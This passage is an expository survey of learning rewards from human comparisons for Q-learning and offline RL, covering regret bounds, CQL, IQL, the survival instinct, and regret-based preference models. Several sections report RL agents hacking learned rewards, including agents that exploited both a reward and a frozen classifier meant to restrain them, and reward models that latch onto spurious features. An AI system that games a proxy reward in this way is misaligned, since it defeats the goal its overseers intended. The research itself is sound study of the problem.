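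$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses this step to reuse one policy for many similar rewards. It also limits what an agent can lose by maximising the wrong one. Let π\* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best policy for the learned reward, and write *V* for the value of a policy under the reward in the subscript. Then

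$$V_r(\pi^*) \le V_{\hat r}(\pi^*) + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \le V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \le V_r(\hat\pi) + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The first step replaces the true reward with the learned one, which changes the value by at most *e*/(1 − γ). The second holds because π̂ is the best policy for the learned reward. The third switches back to the true reward, which again changes the value by at most *e*/(1 − γ). The loss in true value, known as regret, is therefore at most 2*e*/(1 − γ). The factor of two allows for the worst case, in which the learned reward is too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent chooses.

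With γ = 0.9 and an error of at most 0.05, the agent loses at most 1 of the 10 that the known room is worth. With γ = 0.99 it could lose 10, but the room is then worth 100, so the maximum loss is still a tenth of the room's value. The bound assumes that both rewards use the same scale and that the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward. Errors in its Q-values can make the loss exceed the bound.

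In the two-room example, the largest error is 1.5, so the bound on the loss is 30. The actual loss of 10 is within this bound, but the bound is too loose to be useful here.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Tests of a reward model measure its average error over a dataset, but the bound depends on its largest error anywhere. Suppose that one in every 1,000 steps in the dataset comes from the second room and that the reward model is exactly right about the rest. Its average error is 0.0015. If that were the largest error, the agent could lose at most 0.03. It loses 10, over 300 times as much, because it spends nearly all its time in the second room, the only place where the reward model is wrong. If the dataset contains no steps from the second room, the average error is zero and the agent still loses 10.

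*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) provides a bound that uses an average, with a term for how well the data cover the agent's behaviour. The average is the EPIC distance, a measure between 0 and 1 that ignores differences that can't change the best policy, such as a change of scale. The regret is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where *D* is the distance and ‖*R*‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. The factor *K* compares the data with the best policies for the two rewards. If one of these policies makes some transition with a probability of 0.1 at a given time, and that transition makes up 0.001 of the data, then *K* has to be at least 100. If the transition is missing from the data, no value of *K* is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

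Checking *K* requires knowing where the policy trained on the learned reward will go, which the test was supposed to predict. *STARC* (2023) adds that the bound limits only the absolute loss, whereas people usually care about the loss relative to the available reward.

An experiment in the 2020 paper shows that measuring the distance between rewards on the wrong data can mislead. An agent had to get round a wall to a goal. One handwritten reward, called Mirage, equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. It was compared with a reward model trained on synthetic comparisons. On data from an expert, Mirage was much closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.00005, than the preference-trained reward, at 0.1. But new agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while those trained on the preference-trained reward scored −5.6, close to the −5.2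 of agents trained on the true reward.

The ranking reversed when the data mixed expert and random movement, with distances of 0.4 for Mirage and 0.06 for the preference-trained reward. The expert movement took the agent past the wall and the random movement took it off the expert's path, so the combination reached the distant spot.

Tien and colleagues found a similar reversal without designing a task to cause it. On the training data, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one, with EPIC distances of 0.21 and 0.23. On the states that the new agents visited, the larger network was further from the true reward, at 0.71 compared with 0.60.

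Collecting more comparisons doesn't necessarily stop a learned reward from misleading the agent. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the standard Bradley-Terry fit for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They proved that the fitted reward approaches the true one when the error is measured in the directions the comparisons cover. They also constructed a four-action problem where an agent that picks the action with the highest fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are.

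The loss in their example involves no later states, so bootstrapping doesn't contribute to it. The loss comes from taking the maximum over estimates of uneven quality, as Q-learning also does. On the same problem, when an agent lowered its estimates for poorly covered actions, its loss shrank towards zero as comparisons accumulated.

### Feedback and penalties as remedies

Collecting new comparisons of the agent's behavior as it trains doesn't reliably fix a bad reward, even when the comparisons contain no mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues had concluded that this kind of continuing feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari games. Tien and colleagues tested a version of it. After each round of training, they took ten attempts by the latest agent, had the program compare them with one another and with the earlier recordings, and trained both the reward model and the agent further. After 50 rounds,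 the reward model's test error was very low, but the agents still did badly.

They also tried to keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour. They trained a classifier to tell recorded steps from those of an agent that had exploited the reward, and penalised the new agent for steps that looked like the exploiting agent's. This made the problem worse, because the new agent found behaviour that exploited both the reward and the frozen classifier.

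Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, are more optimistic about this kind of penalty. They define reward hacking as occurring when the learned reward correlates with the true one on the states and actions of some base policy, but the correlation breaks down once an agent maximises the learned reward. They proved that a penalty for departing from the base policy can prevent this, and such penalties worked better than the alternatives in four realistic settings. The two results are compatible because a penalty works only if it measures the departure correctly, and a classifier that is never given examples of the agent's new behaviour may not.

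### Tests in changed environments

A relearning test changes the agent but keeps the environment the same, and few experiments have changed both. In the 2020 maze study, new agents also trained on the preference-trained reward in an altered maze. They scored −5.0, better than the −6.6 of agents trained on the true reward, so a simple learned reward can still work after a change of layout. Few tests from 2025 and 2026 put a reward learned from comparisons into a changed environment, and most of these change the reward's inputs or task without training a Q-learning agent from scratch in the new environment.

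*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models after changing only the colours of two cubes. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger cube. In the training comparisons for the pick-up task, that cube was always red, so a reward model could fit every comparison using colour alone. When the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of a reward model given a list of sizes, colours and positions fell from 98% to 54%, about what guessing would achieve. With camera images instead of the list, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, well below chance, because the model usually gave the higher reward to the red cube, which was now the smaller one.

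For reward models trained on two tasks at once, ten times as many comparisons of the same kind raised the accuracy after the swap only from 57% to 69%. Varying the comparisons helped more. The image-based model's accuracy on the picking task rose from 17% to 53% when it was trained on four tasks, in two of which the larger cube was blue.

Hwang and colleagues raised it to 96% by adding a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents behaviour. Training splits the reward into a part along that direction and a remainder, and makes the first part account for the preference. Colour can stay in the remainder, where it no longer affects the choice. The method still worked fairly well when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

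These results depend on a program that always supplied correct reasons. A person might give no reason, or a wrong one, and few people would think to mention that the spoon should stop at the mouth. Hwang and colleagues also used the learned rewards to label fixed datasets, then trained policies on them. More accurate rewards generally led to higher success, but these policies couldn't explore and encounter new errors in the reward.

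The same shortcut appears in reward models for language. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested whether a reward model could find the odd one out among five foods. In its training examples, four foods came from one category, such as fruit, and the fifth from another. The rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" fits every such example. On lists built around another category, the reward model often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

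Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made larger changes in *PrefO2O* and got better results. They collected 100 human comparisons for each of several tasks with simulated robots, then used PEBBLE to train agents on a new task without collecting any human comparisons for it. The program matched pairs of new clips to similar pairs that people had judged and copied their answers, giving less weight to doubtful matches. When the robot also changed, performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. Policies trained in simulation then stacked cubes with a real robot arm in seven of ten trials.

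The copied answers keep updating the reward model while the agent learns, which provides some of the same protection as continuing feedback. The experiment is good evidence that people's judgments about one robot can help train another, but it doesn't test whether a frozen reward would have worked on the second robot.

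## 2023 to 2026: Q-learning from fixed datasets

In the relearning tests, new agents went wrong by reaching states that the frozen reward model's training data barely covered. Offline reinforcement learning prevents this during training because the agent learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. It also suits tasks where trial and error would be dangerous, such as treating patients.

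Learning from preferences then takes three steps. People compare clips from the dataset, a reward model trained on their answers labels every recorded transition with a reward, and a value-based learner trains on the labelled data. The reward model scores only transitions in the dataset, so its errors on other transitions can't enter the training data. It may still mislabel some transitions in the dataset, since people usually compare only a small part of the data. The Q-network can also overvalue actions that the dataset doesn't contain.

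### Why ordinary Q-learning fails offline

As with the recordings of human Atari players, the maximum in the Q-learning target may select an action that nobody tried. Suppose the best action in the next state is the only one recorded, with a value of 1, but the network gives an untried action a value of 6. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, the target is 5.4 when it should be 0.9.

An online agent would try an action whose value it overestimates, get a lower return than it predicted and reduce the estimate. In offline training, no transition in the dataset contains that action, so updates can't check its estimated value against a real outcome. Adding an actor doesn't help, because the actor learns to propose whichever actions the Q-function overestimates.

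Offline learners therefore lower their value estimates for states and actions that the data cover poorly, an approach called pessimism. In the earlier two-room example, a penalty of 1 per step in the unseen room lowers the estimated value of walking there to 0.9 × (1.5 − 1)/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5, less than the 10 for staying.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds pessimism into the loss:

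$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CQL}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,Q(s,a)\Bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\bigr]$$

Here *D* is the dataset and α sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the usual squared error. As in soft Q-learning, the logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum, so the bracket measures how far the highest Q-value in a state is above the value of the recorded action.

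In the example, the recorded action has a value of 1 and the untried action has a value of 6, so the bracket equals about 5.01. Training shrinks the bracket by lowering the untried action's value and raising the recorded action's value. If the untried action's value falls to −1 while the recorded action's value is still 1, the bracket is only 0.13. The margin loss in the 2018 Atari experiments worked similarly, but those agents also played the game, so they could correct their estimates.

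The penalty lowers the estimated values of untried actions, whether they are good or bad. A high α keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, while a low α leaves it at risk of overestimating untried actions. When there are only a few possible actions, CQL is pure Q-learning, but for robots, researchers usually add the penalty to SAC, an actor-critic method.

### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, never asks for the value of an untried action. It learns a value *V* for each state from the recorded actions alone:

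$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\bigr], \qquad w = \begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If τ is 0.5, the state's value is the average Q-value of its recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to the better actions. Suppose half the recordings from a state contain an action with a Q-value of 2 and half contain one with a Q-value of 0. The state's value is then 1 at τ = 0.5, 1.4 at τ = 0.7 and 1.8 at τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, the value approaches the maximum that Q-learning uses, but taken only over the actions recorded in that state.

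The Q-network then trains on targets that use this value:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(\hat r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\bigr]$$

A separate policy network learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by *e*^(β(*Q* − *V*)). With β = 3, the action worth 2 gets about 400 times the weight of the one worth 0. IQL differs from ordinary actor-critic methods because the policy doesn't affect the Q-values. It isn't pure Q-learning either, because the agent uses the policy network to choose actions instead of picking the one with the highest Q-value.

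Both methods assume that the rewards in the dataset are right. Two studies in 2023 gave reason to doubt that a good final score shows that a reward model trained on people's comparisons has captured their preferences.

### Good scores from meaningless rewards

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) examined which public datasets could test a learned reward. Most of their 17 datasets record simulated robots and come from the D4RL collection. They trained offline learners as usual, but replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward, so the rewards contained no information about which behaviour was better.

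Their main results come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better, and learns no Q-values. They also ran CQL, which did at least as well with one of the two uninformative rewards as with the true reward on seven of the 17 datasets.

The effect of replacing the true reward with zero depended heavily on the dataset. On recordings of a half-trained HalfCheetah agent, CQL scored 5,547 with the true reward and 5,037 with zero reward. A reward model that had learned nothing would therefore seem to recover 91% of the true-reward score. On a more varied HalfCheetah dataset, recorded at many stages of an agent's training, the score fell from 5,603 to −512. In a maze where the recordings led to random places, it fell from 108 to 20. All scores are averages over three runs.

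Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and gave agents misleading rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents on robot datasets with five learning algorithms, using rewards of zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The table shows some of their scores, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. ATAC is an actor-critic method proven to be pessimistic. "Medium" data come from a half-trained agent, and "replay" data come from many stages of its training.

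| Dataset and learner | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 85 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 85 | 46 | 55 | 37 | 89 |
| Hopper medium, IQL | 57 | 43 | 53 | 59 | 63 |
| Hopper replay, ATAC | 102 | 99 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Hopper replay, IQL | 61 | 6 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Walker medium, CQL | 81 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
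| HalfCheetah medium, CQL | 57 | – | 43 | 44 | 43 |

Hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. On the medium data, ATAC agents trained with any of the wrong rewards performed better than those trained with the true reward. They also far outperformed the recorded behaviour, which scored 44, and a policy that imitated it, which scored 53.

The column for removed falls matters when judging CQL and IQL. In every Hopper and Walker dataset with a wrong reward, Li and colleagues deleted the final transitions in which a robot falls. Deleting them while keeping the true reward cut CQL's score on Walker from 81 to 2, so CQL's failure there with wrong rewards is weak evidence about the effect of the rewards. They suspect that the value estimates become unstable when no recording has a marked end.

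### How the data can stand in for a reward

A pessimistic agent assigns low value to actions that lead outside the dataset, so it favors staying in states the data cover. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. After they deleted the falls from the hopper's data, falling led to states outside the dataset, and the hopper could stay within it only by continuing to hop.

An agent can learn to hop even when the reward is reversed. Suppose hopping well earns 0.5 per step, so the reversed reward is −0.5. With γ = 0.9, hopping forever is worth −5. If the agent assumes a reward of −1 per step outside the data, falling is worth about −10, so the agent still chooses to hop.

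More formally, Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

Here r̃ is the reward in the dataset, whether or not it is correct, and the cost *c* is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data and 0 for any pair in it. The policy must stay within the data, so the reward only affects which of the policies that meet this constraint is chosen. If all of those policies are good, the choice of reward makes little difference.

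That condition explains the pattern in the table. The replay data for Hopper contain many ways to stay upright, some of them slow, so the agent needs a correct reward to choose among them. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, and keeping to the recorded behaviour doesn't favour fast running. More varied data can thus make an agent more sensitive to mistakes in its reward, although the relearning tests suggested that varied data make the reward more accurate.

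The way people record data can also reveal the goal. In tests with a simulated robot arm, Li and colleagues ended each successful recording at the goal and marked it as finished, so the learner treated the goal as a place where it could stay indefinitely. They cut off failed attempts after 500 steps and did not mark them as finished. CQL then pressed a button at new positions in 83% of attempts with zero reward and 94% with the reversed reward, compared with 88% with the true one. But its success rate at opening a door fell from 82% with the true reward to 7% with zero reward and 0% with the reversed one.

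Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose training settings. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they tried up to four settings, mostly varying the degree of pessimism, and kept the one with the best true score. Someone who had only a wrong reward couldn't do that. The experiments therefore show that training on a wrong reward can produce a good policy, but not that an engineer without the true reward would find it.

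### A safety property and its price

Li and colleagues see the survival instinct partly as a safety property. If the dataset contains only safe situations, and some policy can stay within them, a pessimistic agent tends to stay safe even if its reward is wrong. An engineer can remove dangerous recordings without defining a reward that penalizes the danger.

They tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks by deleting every transition that carried a safety cost and training ATAC on the rest. ATAC kept the total cost within the limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety method chosen separately for each task. But it usually earned less reward than the specialised methods, and on the four tasks that involved circling, its costs were about three to six times the limit. Someone also had to mark the unsafe transitions beforehand.

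This protection limits the harm from unnoticed errors in a learned reward, because an agent that stays near recorded behaviour has fewer chances to reach a situation like the unseen room.

However, people lose influence over an agent whose behaviour barely depends on the reward, because correcting the reward barely changes what the agent does. Suppose every recording of the two-legged Walker showed it hopping on one leg. A pessimistic agent would not learn to use both legs, however many comparisons people made, because a two-legged gait would lie outside the data. Li and colleagues similarly note that social biases in a dataset are hard to remove by relabelling it with a different reward.

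The same insensitivity makes benchmark scores ambiguous. An agent may score well because the reward model learned what people prefer, or because the recordings left the agent little opportunity to do anything else.

### A control experiment for learned rewards

The remedy is to train the same learner on the same dataset with rewards that contain no preferences. Li and colleagues recommend running offline learners on wrong rewards as well as the true one. For a study of preferences, this means comparing the learned reward with zero, random and reversed rewards, with equal effort spent on tuning. A useful summary is the share of the available improvement that the learned reward achieves:

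$$\frac{\text{score with learned reward} - \text{score with zero reward}}{\text{score with true reward} - \text{score with zero reward}}$$

Li and colleagues propose a measure of how much a dataset helps by itself. It divides the best possible score by the gap between that score and the worst score under the three wrong rewards. If the gap is close to zero, the dataset can't test a reward model. Taking the expert's 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.9 for its replay data.

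Shin and colleagues used their own version of this control to select five datasets in which uninformative rewards clearly hurt AWR. One was the maze with random destinations, where six volunteers each compared 100 pairs of clips to teach the agent a goal. With a reward model trained on 15 of their pooled answers, the agent scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for zero reward. The learned reward therefore achieved 88% of the improvement that the true reward gave over zero reward. The agent learned with AWR, however, so the result supports the reward model more than it supports Q-learning.

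With CQL and synthetic labels, scores on the same maze ranged from 1.6 to 115, depending on how the program chose its 15 pairs. On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores 100. A reward learned from so few comparisons may work with one learning algorithm and fail with another.

As another control, Shin and colleagues tested whether opposite preferences produce opposite behaviour. They recorded 1,000 attempts by a cart that moved at random with a pole attached. In an average recording of 200 steps, the pole swung clockwise for 71 steps and counter-clockwise for 72. After training on comparisons that favoured clockwise swinging, the agent swung the pole clockwise for 128 steps. After training on comparisons that favoured counter-clockwise swinging, it swung the pole counter-clockwise for 190. The dataset was the same both times, so the survival instinct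 can't explain both results.

### Comparisons that confuse the goal

The datasets that make pessimism safe may also be bad for learning rewards. If engineers leave out failures, the reward model is trained on few examples of what people dislike. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied this in six small grid worlds. They limited low-scoring attempts to 10% of each dataset, reasoning that failures are costly to collect in the real world.

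In three of the worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Most successful recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water is correlated with success, and a reward model can learn to reward it. The agent can then earn that reward by stopping anywhere. Tien and colleagues had found similar spurious features in robot tasks.

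The other three worlds test the learned reward under a change of environment. In 90% of the training layouts, the goal had the same position or colour, while the test layouts varied it.

Chen and colleagues proposed IMPEC, which gets more comparisons from each human answer. It keeps a ranked list of attempts and inserts each new one by having people compare it with those already there. If people prefer A to B and B to C, the program also records that they prefer A to C, so a strict ranking of 30 attempts yields 435 comparisons. The program chooses the next attempt by estimating which one would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty.

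With the same number of answers, IMPEC raised the average score from 8.7 to 17.7 in a world with a lava barrier and a glass of water. It helped less in the changed environments. Scores rose from 3.5 to 7.2 when the goal's position varied, but when an object's colour or a door's location varied, the improvements were small and could easily be due to chance. Each result is an average over only five runs. In a larger test of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times, which could still be due to chance.

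The standard method also improved with more data, but it needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300 answers. The labels appear to have come from a program with little noise. A ranked list could be less reliable with real people, because one wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong place and create many false comparisons.

Only the reward learning in this study was offline. The agents then learned by trial and error with PPO, a policy gradient method, so they could depart from the recorded behaviour and exploit the reward. Chen and colleagues ran no control with trivial rewards, but they needed one less, since an agent that explores freely learns nothing from a reward of zero. Their results are evidence that learning a reward from fixed comparisons can produce the wrong goal, but they don't show whether pessimistic Q-learning would have kept the agents from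 pursuing it.

### Learning from ten comparisons

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained IQL on rewards learned from only ten comparisons per task. With so few comparisons, the main distribution shift is between the labelled clips and the rest of the dataset. OPRIDE tries to reduce this shift by choosing comparisons carefully and then giving less weight to uncertain values.

To choose a comparison, the program trains several reward models and a value function for each. It looks for two clips on which the value functions disagree about which is better:

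$$\bigl|\,(V_i(\text{clip 1}) - V_j(\text{clip 1})) - (V_i(\text{clip 2}) - V_j(\text{clip 2}))\,\bigr|$$

If one function values the clips at 10 and 2 and another values them at 4 and 6, the result is 10. Yang and colleagues use values because disagreement about rewards can be irrelevant. For example, two actions may have very uncertain rewards yet both lead to a dead end that a good policy would avoid, so comparing them wastes a question. Choosing pairs by values raised the score from 10 to 79 on a task where the robot arm inserts a peg.

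OPRIDE implements pessimism by lowering the discount factor γ, typically to 0.7, where the Q-functions disagree most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. This would cut the value of being in the unseen room from 15 to 5. The method assumes positive rewards, since a lower γ raises the value of a stream of negative rewards.

Unlike most studies of learned rewards, OPRIDE includes the control with trivial rewards for seven robot arm tasks. The table also shows the best score from four rival methods that, like OPRIDE, learned from ten comparisons and used IQL.

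| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | Best rival | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee push | 8 | 6 | 1 | 42 | 59 |
| Disassemble | 9 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 27 |
| Hammer | 38 | 46 | 23 | 34 | 50 |
| Push | 58 | 34 | 5 | 31 | 59 |
| Push past a wall | 82 | 80 | 18 | 89 | 102 |
| Soccer | 33 | 41 | 44 | 51 | 45 |
| Sweep | 29 | 29 | 25 | 73 | 79 |

OPRIDE clearly beat the trivial rewards at coffee pushing and sweeping, so its ten comparisons must have provided some information about those tasks. At pushing and soccer, its advantage over the best trivial reward was within the variation between runs. In three tasks, zero reward also beat all four rivals. On the push task, an agent trained without preference data scored 58, almost matching OPRIDE's 59. Without this control, OPRIDE's score would look like a large improvement over the best rival's 31.

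Yang and colleagues made their datasets harder than Li and colleagues' by filling 95% of each with attempts of mostly random actions. That may be why reversed rewards lowered scores so much on some tasks. The score for zero reward on the push task is still puzzling. With zero reward, all of IQL's values should be zero and all its weights equal, so it should imitate the data, but imitation scored only 1 in another of their tests.

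On the push task, OPRIDE scored 77 with 20 comparisons and 84 with 100, well above the zero-reward control's 58. Twenty comparisons were therefore enough to show that preferences mattered on this task, but 10 were too few.

A program seems to have generated the labels for the robot tasks. In a separate test, 15 people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE beat the same competing methods in all five, scoring 257 in *Breakout* compared with 154 for the next best. This test did not include trivial rewards, so the study never combines them with human labels.

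### Annotators who disagree

In larger projects, the preferences come from many people with different standards. One may prefer a fast gait and another a steady one, so a single reward model is a compromise between them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this disagreement among annotators but doesn't test new situations.

Their reward model contains four smaller models, called experts, and a router that decides how much each counts. For a clip σ, the reward at step *t* is

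$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^{\,k}(\sigma)$$

where the weights *g*ₖ add up to 1. The router looks at the whole clip, so the model can, for example, give more weight to balance in some kinds of movement and to speed in others. An extra term in the loss keeps one expert from taking over.

The weights depend on the clip, not on the person judging it, so PrefMoE predicts the same probability for two annotators who disagree about a pair. It can capture standards that vary with the behaviour, but it can't give each annotator a separate reward, and it doesn't determine whose preference the agent should follow.

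All the preference labels came from people, with 100 crowdsourced annotators for the walking robot and maze tasks and ten for the robot arm tasks. IQL then trained policies on the labelled datasets. On six walking robot datasets, PrefMoE averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same architecture with one expert and 60.7 for an ordinary reward model that judges each step separately. On the arm tasks, the gain over one expert was only about one percentage point.

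The benefit of using several experts seems to come from handling diverse answers. On the walking tasks, PrefMoE with four experts did about as well as the version with one when the labels came from only ten annotators, and its advantage grew with the number of annotators. When Yuan and colleagues reversed an additional 30% of the answers, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score, while the version with one expert kept 74%.

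Yuan and colleagues didn't run a control with trivial rewards, although half of their walking datasets mix expert and half-trained behaviour, which can make a reward unnecessary. On the HalfCheetah dataset of this kind, PrefMoE scored 83.7 and its version with one expert scored 79.8. Li and colleagues had reached 81.2 on the same data using CQL with zero reward. Because the learners differ, this comparison doesn't prove that the preferences were redundant, but we also can't conclude from PrefMoE's score alone that they mattered.

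The replay data for Hopper give better evidence that people's answers can help. PrefMoE scored 85.8 on this dataset. In Li and colleagues' experiments, IQL scored 61 with the true reward and at most 17 with the wrong ones. The ordinary reward model scored 27.5, close to the 26.7 that Li and colleagues got by imitating the data. On this dataset, people's answers seem to have helped only when the reward model could judge a movement as a whole.

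## 2023 to 2025: reading preferences as information about Q-values

Nearly all the reward models described so far assume that a person compares two clips by adding up the reward inside each. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available, which depends on what would happen after the clip ends. Preferences would then be information about Q-values. An agent that treats them as information about rewards and runs Q-learning on the result risks counting future rewards twice.

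### Two ways to judge a clip

Researchers call the usual assumption the partial-return model, because it uses only the part of the total reward that falls within each clip. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to *R*₁ − *R*₂, the difference in summed reward.

The alternative, the regret model, replaces the reward of each step with the optimal advantage of the action:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

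The best action in a state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. A clip's regret *G* is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and people tend to prefer the clip with less of it:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_2-G_1)}}$$

Suppose an agent moving through a grid receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Each step away receives −1 and adds a step to the remaining journey, so its advantage is −2. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, while the first has none, and the regret model gives the first a 98% chance of being preferred.

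The two models can also favour opposite clips. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The partial-return model favours the first clip because only the second car has lost any reward so far. The regret model favours the second, as most people probably would.

Judgments of outcomes also depend on luck, so even error-free ones couldn't settle the earlier choice between a safe 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble even in a clip where it loses, because it was the better decision. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies, even if some answers are wrong.

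### Evidence from a delivery game

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

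The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate both the partial return and the regret of every clip. The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the participant's actual answer. The improvement is real but modest, and neither model predicts individual answers well.

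A second, more direct test is limited to pairs of clips with the same difference in collected reward. Participants still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end, which the partial-return model can't explain.

With about 180 or more answers, rewards fitted under either model led to nearly optimal policies, but with 18 to 90, those fitted under the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model, which did worse than a random policy without them. These results come from a single small game without randomness, and the participants had just learned its exact rewards.

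### What the person has to know

A person must have some idea of the best action to judge by regret, and people often want an agent's help because they don't. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a mistaken belief can corrupt the learned reward. In its example, a grid has a treasure on the right, and a person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may prefer a clip in which the agent goes left. An algorithm that assumes the person judges by regret, and is given the real layout, can fit that choice only by inferring a large reward on the left.

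Their alternative scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward it collects plus the future reward that the person expects from its final state:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

The algorithm learns *r* and *V* separately, and *V* may be wrong. In the treasure example, the mistake about the layout affects *V* but not *r*. Marklund and Van Roy proved that the learned *r* ranks possible futures as the person would if some reward function can express the person's preferences and the person uses one consistent picture of the world to imagine how every clip continues.

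*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) requires still less of the person, who only has to estimate how well the policy shown in the clip would do after the clip ends. It adds that policy's Q-value at the end of the clip, with some allowance for error, to the reward collected during the clip.

Another option is to compare whole attempts. If two attempts start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, partial return and regret predict the same preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human feedback on whole attempts for this reason. Comparing whole attempts makes it harder to work out which steps led to the preference, however.

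### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Fitting a reward under the regret model takes a lot of computation because the optimal Q-values change whenever the reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximated these values using policies prepared in advance, which worked in small grids. Most researchers kept using the partial-return fit. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examined what that fit learns if people judge by regret.

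Both models predict people's choices from the difference between two sums, so a network trained on those choices approximates whatever quantity people were adding up. If that quantity is the optimal advantage, the "reward" that engineers pass to Q-learning is an estimate of *A*\*.

If the estimate is exact, the mistake does no harm. The proof takes four steps:

1. No advantage is above 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0.
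2. Every state has an action with an advantage of 0. An agent that always takes such an action collects exactly 0, so the best possible value of every state is 0.
3. The Q-value of an action under the new reward is therefore *A*\*(*s*, *a*) + γ × 0 = *A*\*(*s*, *a*).
4. The action with the highest new Q-value is the one with the highest advantage, which is also the best action under the original reward.

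The third step also makes Q-learning redundant, because Q-learning would return the same numbers it was given. The agent can act greedily, choosing the action with the highest fitted value in each state, and the discount factor makes no difference. TAMER's agents also acted greedily, using scores in which trainers had already allowed for later consequences.

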